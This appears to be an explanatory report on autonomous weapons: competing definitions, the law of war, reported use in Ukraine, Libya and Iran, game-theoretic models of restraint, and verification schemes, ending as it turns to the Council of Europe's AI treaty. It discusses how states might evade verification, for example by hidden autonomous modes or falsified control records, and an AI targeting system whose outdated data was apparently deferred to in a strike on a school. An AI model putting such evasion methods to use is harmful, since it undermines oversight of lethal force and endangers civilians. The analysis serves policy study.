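# Autonomous weapons and the AI arms race: can agreements that leave out defence, or lack legal force, bind states?

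## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to bind a state?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples range from the decades-old guns that warships carry against incoming missiles to recent drones that search an area for targets. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The talks take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, by adding protocols.

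No treaty yet deals with autonomous weapons as a class. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, leaves out national defence. Most promises between governments about military AI have no legal force. Whether either kind of agreement can limit the spread of autonomous weapons depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what it takes to bind a state.

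### Defining the weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same words and also explains how the weapons work. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal. The weapon applies force when the reading fits a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. So the user cannot know in advance exactly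 what the weapon will strike, or when and where. By this description, a weapon with a crude trigger and no AI can be autonomous.

The newest wording comes from a UN report that the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, adopted on 4 September 2026 by consensus, meaning that no party objected. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, analyses paragraph 25 of the report in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The paragraph describes a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together" that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the human operator, resulting in loss of life.

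The group spent a good deal of time on the verb "identify". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that monitors the talks, lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. The worry was that a state could give a person a token part in one of the three functions and then declare the weapon outside the definition.

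Four examples show how far the wordings agree. They can be ranked by how much a person still decides at the moment of the strike.

A decision-support system, at one end of the spectrum, is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who decides, such as an officer choosing whether to attack. Automatic missile defences on warships come next. They detect and fire on airborne threats by themselves, normally while an operator watches and can stop them. The best-known example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that more than twenty other states have adopted, according to Sari (2026).

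The Harpy is further along. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying explosive that circles an area until it finds something to attack. Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off. People have chosen the area and the kind of target, but the weapon picks the individual radar. The mine belongs at the far end, even though it may contain no computer. Somebody chose where to put it, perhaps years ago, and its target is whoever or whatever sets it off.

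| Example | UN wording (2026) | ICRC | U.S. Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that recommends targets | No, if a person really decides | No | No, it is not a weapon system |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, as "operator-supervised" |
| Loitering munition that searches for targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mine | Unsettled | Yes | Outside the directive's scope |

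In the mine row, the ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive excludes them by name, even if they might otherwise fit its definition. Under the UN wording, the classification depends on whether a pressure fuse can be said to "identify" anything.

The expert group's wording probably covers missile defence, judging by a statement from its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last week, he said for the record that the wording depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals based on those but had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot take a gun out of the category by calling it defensive if the gun can kill, as one that can hit a crewed aircraft surely can.

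Capability is a broad criterion that fits poorly with how militaries operate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. On the chair's reading, the capability alone would bring the drone under the UN wording. The Pentagon's directive gives more weight to intention, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected.

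The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows why outsiders struggle to tell whether a weapon is autonomous. After a 2021 UN report on its possible use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked on its own, but the manufacturer disputed that. Whether the drone counts as autonomous can depend on a setting or an order that no inspector sees.

Two points remain unclear. The first is when an operator counts as having selected a group of targets. Under both the Pentagon's wording and the UN chair's reading, an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, but one who specifies only a model of tank has left the selection to the machine. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation sighted twenty minutes earlier, which has since scattered. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is no longer clear that a person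 selected those targets.

The line between weapons and software is also blurred. Earlier UN drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari argues that the newer wording, "operating together", is looser, because the networked sensors, analytical software and launchers that contribute to a strike may change from one strike to the next. A program that recommends targets to an officer could later send them straight to a launcher, and it would then be part of an autonomous weapon.

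### The law of war and human control

International humanitarian law, the law of war, already applies to all of these weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objects (distinction). They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take feasible precautions, which include checking that the target is what they think it is. The law also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. According to the *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group known as the GGE on LAWS, these rules bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines.

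Experts disagree about how a person can meet these duties with a weapon that chooses its own target. The ICRC holds that machines cannot take over legal judgements, so before activating the weapon the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, and at activation there is no object to check yet. On this view, the machine must do some of the checking, or no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

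Sari seems right that a machine does part of the checking, but the ICRC's demand can be met in some places. A commander who activates a missile-defence gun for ten minutes on an empty stretch of sea can survey nearly everything it might hit, but could not do so in a town. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, place and duration.

The degree to which humans decide on the use of force is usually called "human control", but governments disagree about which adjective to put before it. The ICRC calls for "meaningful human control". The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not demand constant control. American diplomats said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately open because the right level varies with the circumstances. The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

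Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control matters but that each state should choose its form, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft's list of measures is more informative than the phrases about human control. It included limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, a means of switching the weapon off in time, and a ban on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.

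### How a state commits itself

A treaty creates legal obligations only for the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and in many countries ratification requires a vote in parliament. A party that breaks the treaty must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the states it has injured may respond with countermeasures short of force. No international police force can compel a state to comply, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. Treaties normally allow a party to withdraw after a period of notice. Without such a clause, a party may be unable to leave lawfully.

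The CCW depends on protocols, which are treaties attached to another treaty. A state must accept at least two of them when it joins and may decline the rest, so membership of the convention would not commit it to a future protocol on autonomous weapons. A conference would first have to adopt such a protocol, and a single objection there blocks a decision. Each state would then decide whether to accept it, and it would need twenty acceptances to enter into force. A party can leave on one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

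Customary international law forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to. A customary rule binds every state, including those that never joined a treaty on the subject, except a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Breaking the rule has the same legal consequences as breaking a treaty. A state cannot withdraw from the rule by giving notice, and the rule changes only as general practice changes or as states agree on something different among themselves.

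Governments watch for this, as Türkiye did before the expert group adopted its report in September 2026. It said it would join the consensus, but that in accepting passages containing the word "must" it was not acknowledging them as settled custom, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks. If the rules in those passages were custom, staying out of the treaty would not exempt Türkiye from them.

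The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, and on a subject like weapons they are only recommendations, even for the states that voted for them. Ignoring one does not in itself break the law, and there is nothing to withdraw from. A resolution can sound binding, as when the Assembly reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war "must not be used". That obligation is real, but it comes from the law of war. A resolution can still matter legally in an indirect way, as evidence of what states believe the law to be.

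A political commitment is a declaration, code or pledge that a state endorses without accepting a legal obligation. A minister's approval is usually enough. Breaking it may bring embarrassment or retaliation in kind, but no legal claim, and a government can leave by saying so or by quietly ceasing to comply. (In rare cases a public declaration does bind the state that makes it, if the state meant it to.)

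A government can set national policy without any other state's consent, and those who violate the policy answer to their own superiors. The government can also change it. In 2026, for example, the White House ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days.

States are still choosing among these forms. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties instructed the expert group to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. JURIST reported that they postponed deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

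### Two questions and two tests

An agreement can fail to bind states on autonomous weapons because it leaves out defence or because it lacks legal force, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is law for the states that join it, but it does not cover defence, so a party can build autonomous weapons without breaching it. A political declaration on military AI does address the subject, but a state that disregards it breaks no law because the declaration is not legally binding.

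"Bind" also has more than one meaning. A state is *bound in law* if it has a legal obligation that covers the conduct in question. It is *restrained in practice* if the agreement changes what it does, for instance by leading it to cancel a weapon, delay it or use it more narrowly. Neither implies the other, because states break treaties they have ratified and sometimes keep promises that no court could enforce.

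Of the two, practice is much harder to establish, because it requires judging what a state would otherwise have done. According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with an operator supervising. This fairly cautious behaviour can't be the result of a treaty on autonomous weapons, because none exists. The general law of war may account for part of it, as may unreliable technology or commanders' reluctance to use a weapon that might hit the wrong target. The ICRC also sees militaries beginning to loosen their limits on where and against what they use these weapons, which is some evidence that the caution was partly a matter of convenience.

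## Are states in an arms race, and when can limits hold in one?

### How far the weapons have spread

Some autonomous weapons spread long ago, such as the Phalanx gun and the Harpy, which Israel has exported since the 1990s. It is much harder to tell whether cheap drones that choose their own targets are spreading too, because manufacturers and armies use "autonomous" loosely, even for a drone that only flies home by itself.

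The most famous reported use of autonomous weapons is also one of the most weakly supported. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces of the Tripoli government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a drone that carries an explosive charge, among the weapons used against those troops, and wrote that it was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had picked a target by itself on any particular occasion. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, says only that early models of autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023.

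Ukraine is much better documented. The most striking figure comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, who says that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reported in September in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. But that figure includes drones that a person steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy.

Both armies use AI terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video link and marks a target on the screen, and software then tracks the image and steers the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. Because a person has picked the target, this counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, confirms that both sides have fielded drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates and guides the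 drone to them. McAuliffe judges that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. The Ukrainian news agency UNN similarly reported the same month, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that the technology helps drones under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), a newsletter relaying an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the research firm Molfar. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and they run on a Raspberry Pi 4 hobbyist computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The newsletter also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones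 over Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours and thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its optical guidance.

These second-hand accounts come from a country under attack and describe what some designs can do, so they do not establish that the drones of 2 December chose their own targets. It seems likely that Russia now has weapons that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but it is unknown how often it lets them choose their targets.

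The evidence on exports mostly concerns drones and the knowledge to make them. McAuliffe recounts that Russia could not produce enough one-way attack drones early in the war, so it turned to Iran for technical help and then built up its own capacity. Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and around 30 that make or develop them, but people controlled those weapons remotely. An army that has such drones may need only new software to make them autonomous, and voluntary export controls on missiles and drones are poorly suited to restricting trade in $100 computers. Armed groups such as Islamic State and the Houthis have used armed drones for years. There is little public evidence that any of them has used one that selects its own targets, although they could afford the parts.

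The United States is reorganising its forces around uncrewed weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

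An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authority if Congress does not act.

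The command's name suggests more autonomy than its stated mission, which is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" includes drones that a person flies by remote control, so although the plan is good evidence that the United States intends to field drones in very large numbers, it is weak evidence about how many will select their own targets.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

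Of the AI used in the 2026 war on Iran, decision-support systems drew the most attention. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause was Maven's processing of old data, which still classified the site as a military compound although it had been a school for over a decade. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon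 had not released its own findings by 26 November (Newsweek).

If the investigation is right, people approved a target that a program had presented, and the missile went where they sent it. Neither the program nor the missile was an autonomous weapon, so a treaty banning autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike. Wan and colleagues believe that the pace of operations led people to effectively defer to the software. If so, a record that a human approved a strike is of little use unless it also shows that the human had the time and information to refuse.

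### Is it a race?

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for two competitions that are only loosely connected. Armies compete to field weapons that find and hit targets with less human help, and in Ukraine the necessary parts are cheap and widely available. Companies and governments, mainly American and Chinese, also compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI, which requires enormous data centres. Better general AI may well improve military software, but capping the training of large models would not stop armies from using drones with hobbyist computers on board, nor would a ban on autonomous weapons shut down the data centres.

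Checking compliance would also differ. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far the uranium is enriched, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

There is a reasonable case against calling the competition in either autonomous weapons or general AI an arms race. In a strict arms race, each rival builds more because the other does, but much of the demand for autonomous weapons has other causes. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* mentions that they can work without a constant communication link, help with troop shortages, and cost little to lose. An army with too few soldiers and a jammed radio link would want them even if its enemy had none. In general AI, the main competitors are companies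 seeking customers, and a country can benefit from another's advances in medicine or software, but not from its missiles. Talk of a race may also help create one, since a government that believes its rivals will never stop has little reason to stop.

Some motives for autonomous weapons do depend on the rival. Altmann thinks the strongest is reaction time. A remote operator needs seconds to communicate and perhaps minutes to think, while a machine can respond in a fraction of a second. This difference hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but it can decide who fires first against an equal one. Altmann therefore expects that once one important state deploys autonomous weapons, others will follow out of fear, even if the weapons are likely to violate the law of war. American policy is openly competitive. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that the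 United States vowed to dominate autonomous weapons in its 2025 National Security Strategy. A Pentagon memo on accelerating AI followed in January 2026.

The term "arms race" fits Russia and Ukraine fairly well. For major powers at peace, the evidence is mostly plans and declarations, which may or may not lead to weapons. The prospects for limits depend less on whether the term applies than on what each state wants. If a government would build these weapons whatever its rivals did, and did not much mind if they built them too, the rivals would have nothing to offer in return for restraint. Limits have a chance when each side would like to build the weapons but would prefer that neither side did.

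### A model of mutual restraint

A simple model shows when such limits can hold. Two states face each other over many rounds, and in every round each decides whether to build autonomous weapons or refrain. If both refrain, each receives a payoff of 3. If both build, each receives 1, because both have spent money and neither is safer. If only one builds, it receives 4 and the other receives 0.

If there were only one round, each side would do better by building, whatever the other did. It would get 4 instead of 3 if the other side didn't build, and 1 instead of 0 if it did. Both would therefore build and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had built. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

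Repetition can change the result because if one state cheats now, the other may stop showing restraint later. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. At *d* = 0.8, a payoff in the next round counts for 80% of the same payoff now, and one in the round after that for 64%. Suppose the other state takes *k* rounds to discover cheating and then builds for ever.

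For *k* rounds the cheater receives 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1 per round. Afterwards it receives 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 per round for good. In today's terms the gains add up to (1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) and the losses to 2*d*^*k*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay as long as the losses are at least as large as the gains, so 2*d*^*k* must be at least 1 − *d*^*k*. That simplifies to one condition:

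*d*^*k* ≥ 1/3

At *d* = 0.8, a state collects 15 in total if it and its rival always refrain. The table compares this with what the state would collect by cheating.

| Rounds until discovery (*k*) | *d*^*k* | Total from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 10.40 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.51 | 12.32 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.41 | 13.86 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.33 (just under 1/3) | 15.08 | No |

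At *d* = 0.8, restraint holds with a delay of up to four rounds. More patient states can tolerate longer delays, so the limit rises to ten rounds at *d* = 0.9 and falls to one at *d* = 0.5. The limit also falls as the payoff from building alone grows. If that payoff were 6 instead of 4, states with *d* = 0.8 could tolerate a delay of only two rounds.

Neither side has to trust the other in this model. Each need only expect that cheating will be discovered soon enough to make it not worthwhile, and if the payoff from building alone were below 3, they would not even need that. This may be why some bans work without any policing. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and on expanding "dumdum" bullets although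 nobody verifies them. An army gives up little by doing without a blinding laser, but Altmann's point about reaction time suggests that it might give up a good deal more by doing without autonomous weapons.

Most of the model's many omissions make restraint look easier than it is. For example, punishment is automatic in the model, but governments hesitate. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, *k* should include the years a government hesitates after discovering a violation.

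The model also has no false alarms. With a weapon like the Kargu-2, where outsiders can't tell what happened, one mistaken accusation could end cooperation for good. The model has only two players, with identical payoffs, while a real agreement would need to cover dozens of states and cope with armed groups that never joined. It also excludes the possibility that cheating wins a war outright, which would leave no later round in which to punish it.

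Some states may not want equal restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims of negotiation, and a state seeking advantage wants limits that hurt its rival more than itself. But states can also punish a small breach with a small response and then return to the agreement, which helps limits hold.

The model also takes *k* as fixed, although a state could shorten it by letting inspectors in. Many refuse.

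### The danger of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an honest state may have good reason to refuse inspection, even though refusing makes it look guilty. Inspectors who can see enough to verify an agreement may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

The two political scientists begin with a puzzle. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states seldom limit arms, yet a state can dispel that fear by giving its rival enough access. They model a state that may secretly arm and a rival that watches it and can respond by arming or attacking. If the rival relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

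*d*[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a round, and *q* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. (A successful attempt becomes known at once.) *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war, compared with what they would get if it collapsed. *G* is what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The faster a state can arm and the more it gains from doing so, the better the rival's intelligence has to be.

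When intelligence is not good enough, inspections can raise *q*, but they also reveal more than whether the state is arming. If they didn't, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation. Access has to be deep enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements, so no deal is possible.

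Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed to see that office because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Officials in Washington largely took his refusals as proof that he had weapons to hide.

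Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies were enough to check compliance. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which could have led France to doubt British guarantees.

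The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without revealing too much else. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on close inspection with access to only one production facility, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it. Political change may have helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) develops the idea that leadership transitions and other domestic upheavals can open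 the way to arms control.

The interwar evidence is particularly good because British officials wrote down their reasons at the time. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this trade-off is less secure, because it assumes the Bush administration would have called off the invasion if it had been sure that Iraq was disarmed.

### Telling military from civilian technology

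*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread. For example, an inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war, and perhaps how the company designs its power systems.

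They applied both measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the military or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles since 1970: substantial limits | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

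Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. Early drones were easier to distinguish, and states managed to restrict them without inspections. Drones entered the dead zone when cheap commercial models arrived that looked much like military ones.

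The two studies give different reasons why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that observers could now tell missiles from space rockets, because missiles had moved into hardened silos while space rockets stayed on well-known launch pads. Both changes probably helped. Which one mattered more is relevant to autonomous weapons, because states can buy better satellites but can't easily make a software setting visible from the air.

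Vaynman and Volpe's study of 24 technologies cannot prove that the dead zone prevents agreement. They assigned the categories themselves, only five cases fall into the dead zone, and states may have had other reasons not to limit those technologies. AI is not among the 24. Vaynman and Volpe extend their theory to it in their conclusion, where they expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and present in nearly everything. They suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, but acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

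### When autonomy is a software setting

If an agreement on autonomous weapons banned autonomous attack but allowed remote control, inspectors would need to tell armed drones from civilian ones, and also autonomous from remote-controlled versions of the same armed drone. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that conversion "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

In principle, inspectors could read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to reject that as far too intrusive. An inspection would also prove little, since a crew could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Sharing the code carries a security risk too, because an enemy who learned from it how a drone recognises a tank might also learn how to disguise one.

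Reading an autonomous weapon's code might not reveal what the weapon would do. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, but no comparable method can detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would universally accept.

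In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a secret attempt is likely to succeed quickly and unlikely to be noticed. In the simpler model, *k* could be very large, because a state might keep an autonomous mode switched off until a war began.

Gubrud and Altmann have a partial answer. Armies need weapons that work in practice, so a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing under full autonomous control, which is difficult to hide on a large scale. If Luzghin is right about the purpose of the strikes on Kyiv, observers noticed the testing, but they could not see from the ground which drones, if any, were choosing their own targets.

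A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be far easier to check, because bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings are visible from outside. Altmann considers it the best option in theory but believes it is too late, because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up. He argued in 2024 that a ban on autonomous attack alone was still possible because weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models. That was doubtful even then, since the Harpy has searched for radars for decades, and the December reports from Ukraine make it more doubtful.

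Compliance checks could also be built into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether devices meant to verify how AI chips are used could be adapted to military systems. A state could switch off a device that only verified compliance and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind, much as in the model with a short delay. A device that enforced the rules would give a stronger guarantee, but an army would have to go to war with weapons that the device might stop from following orders. The guarantee would also depend on the army not buying a $100 computer without the device.

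### Recording human control

Gubrud and Altmann propose to leave the software alone and check afterwards whether a person decided on each attack. Their treaty would ban autonomous attack and permit remotely operated weapons, provided that an accountable operator, under an accountable commander, selected every target. A narrow exception would cover defences against incoming missiles and shells. Altmann updated the scheme in 2024. It works as follows:

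1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of operator and commander. The weapon separately records when it fired. The state keeps both records.
2. A computer calculates a "hash" of each record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone later changed even one bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
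3. A sealed "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the code with the time of the command. The station also sends its code to a glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections or over a secure connection.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the full records of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recalculates the codes and compares them.

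Suspicion would be justified, for example, if a weapon reacted too fast for a human to be controlling it, or if a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. Altmann expects the additional cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks.

The scheme is a clever response to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because stolen codes would be useless to a spy, and the state hands over its footage only after the footage has lost most of its military value. It also follows Vaynman and Volpe's later advice by regulating an army's conduct rather than its drones' capabilities.

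But the codes can verify only attacks that somebody recorded, and an army could keep a second stock of drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they add national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where such weapons are developed, made and stored. They think these measures would expose any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That may be true of large aircraft, but it is less convincing for small drones assembled from commercial parts, in a war where drones carry out nearly all the strikes and each strike would need its own record.

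A hash also proves only that nobody altered a record after sealing it. The record itself may be false. For example, a program could have issued the command while the video showed an actor's hands moving. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They want commanders to judge targets without relying on machine assessment, a much stricter standard than armies with systems like Maven appear to follow. An operator who approved every suggestion within two seconds could still leave a full set of valid hashes, although the full record would show how quickly each approval was made.

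Jamming creates a more practical problem, because the scheme needs a working link. The station has to send its code to the weapon after the command to attack, and in Altmann's variant for drones that destroy themselves, the drone sends its last data back to the station. Armies want autonomy partly because these links fail. If a drone with terminal guidance lost contact after a person had properly chosen the target, the missing code would look the same as a violation. But if the treaty excused lost contact, the easiest way for a state to cheat would be to claim that a link had failed.

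A mode that an army is saving for a major war also won't appear in records of past attacks. In such a war, a government may care little about what happens after the next few months, so *d* would fall and the threat of ending cooperation would no longer deter it. Peacetime testing would therefore be the best chance of discovering the mode early enough.

Altmann nonetheless thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He thinks states could try out the records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. In 2024, eleven years after the first proposal, he still listed a systematic study of cheating among the remaining tasks.

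## Why do AI treaties and laws leave out national defence?

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the European Union's AI Act and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI all set general rules but leave out defence, so the governments that wrote them never had to work out how to inspect a drone. The most common official explanation is that the organisation concerned has no power over defence. That explanation works fairly well for the EU, less well for the Council of Europe and not at all for the UN.

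### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Framework Convention on AI obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with all three. Among other things, a party must assess risks, set up oversight, provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and report to a conference of the parties. Article 3 defines the treaty's scope, with three exceptions.

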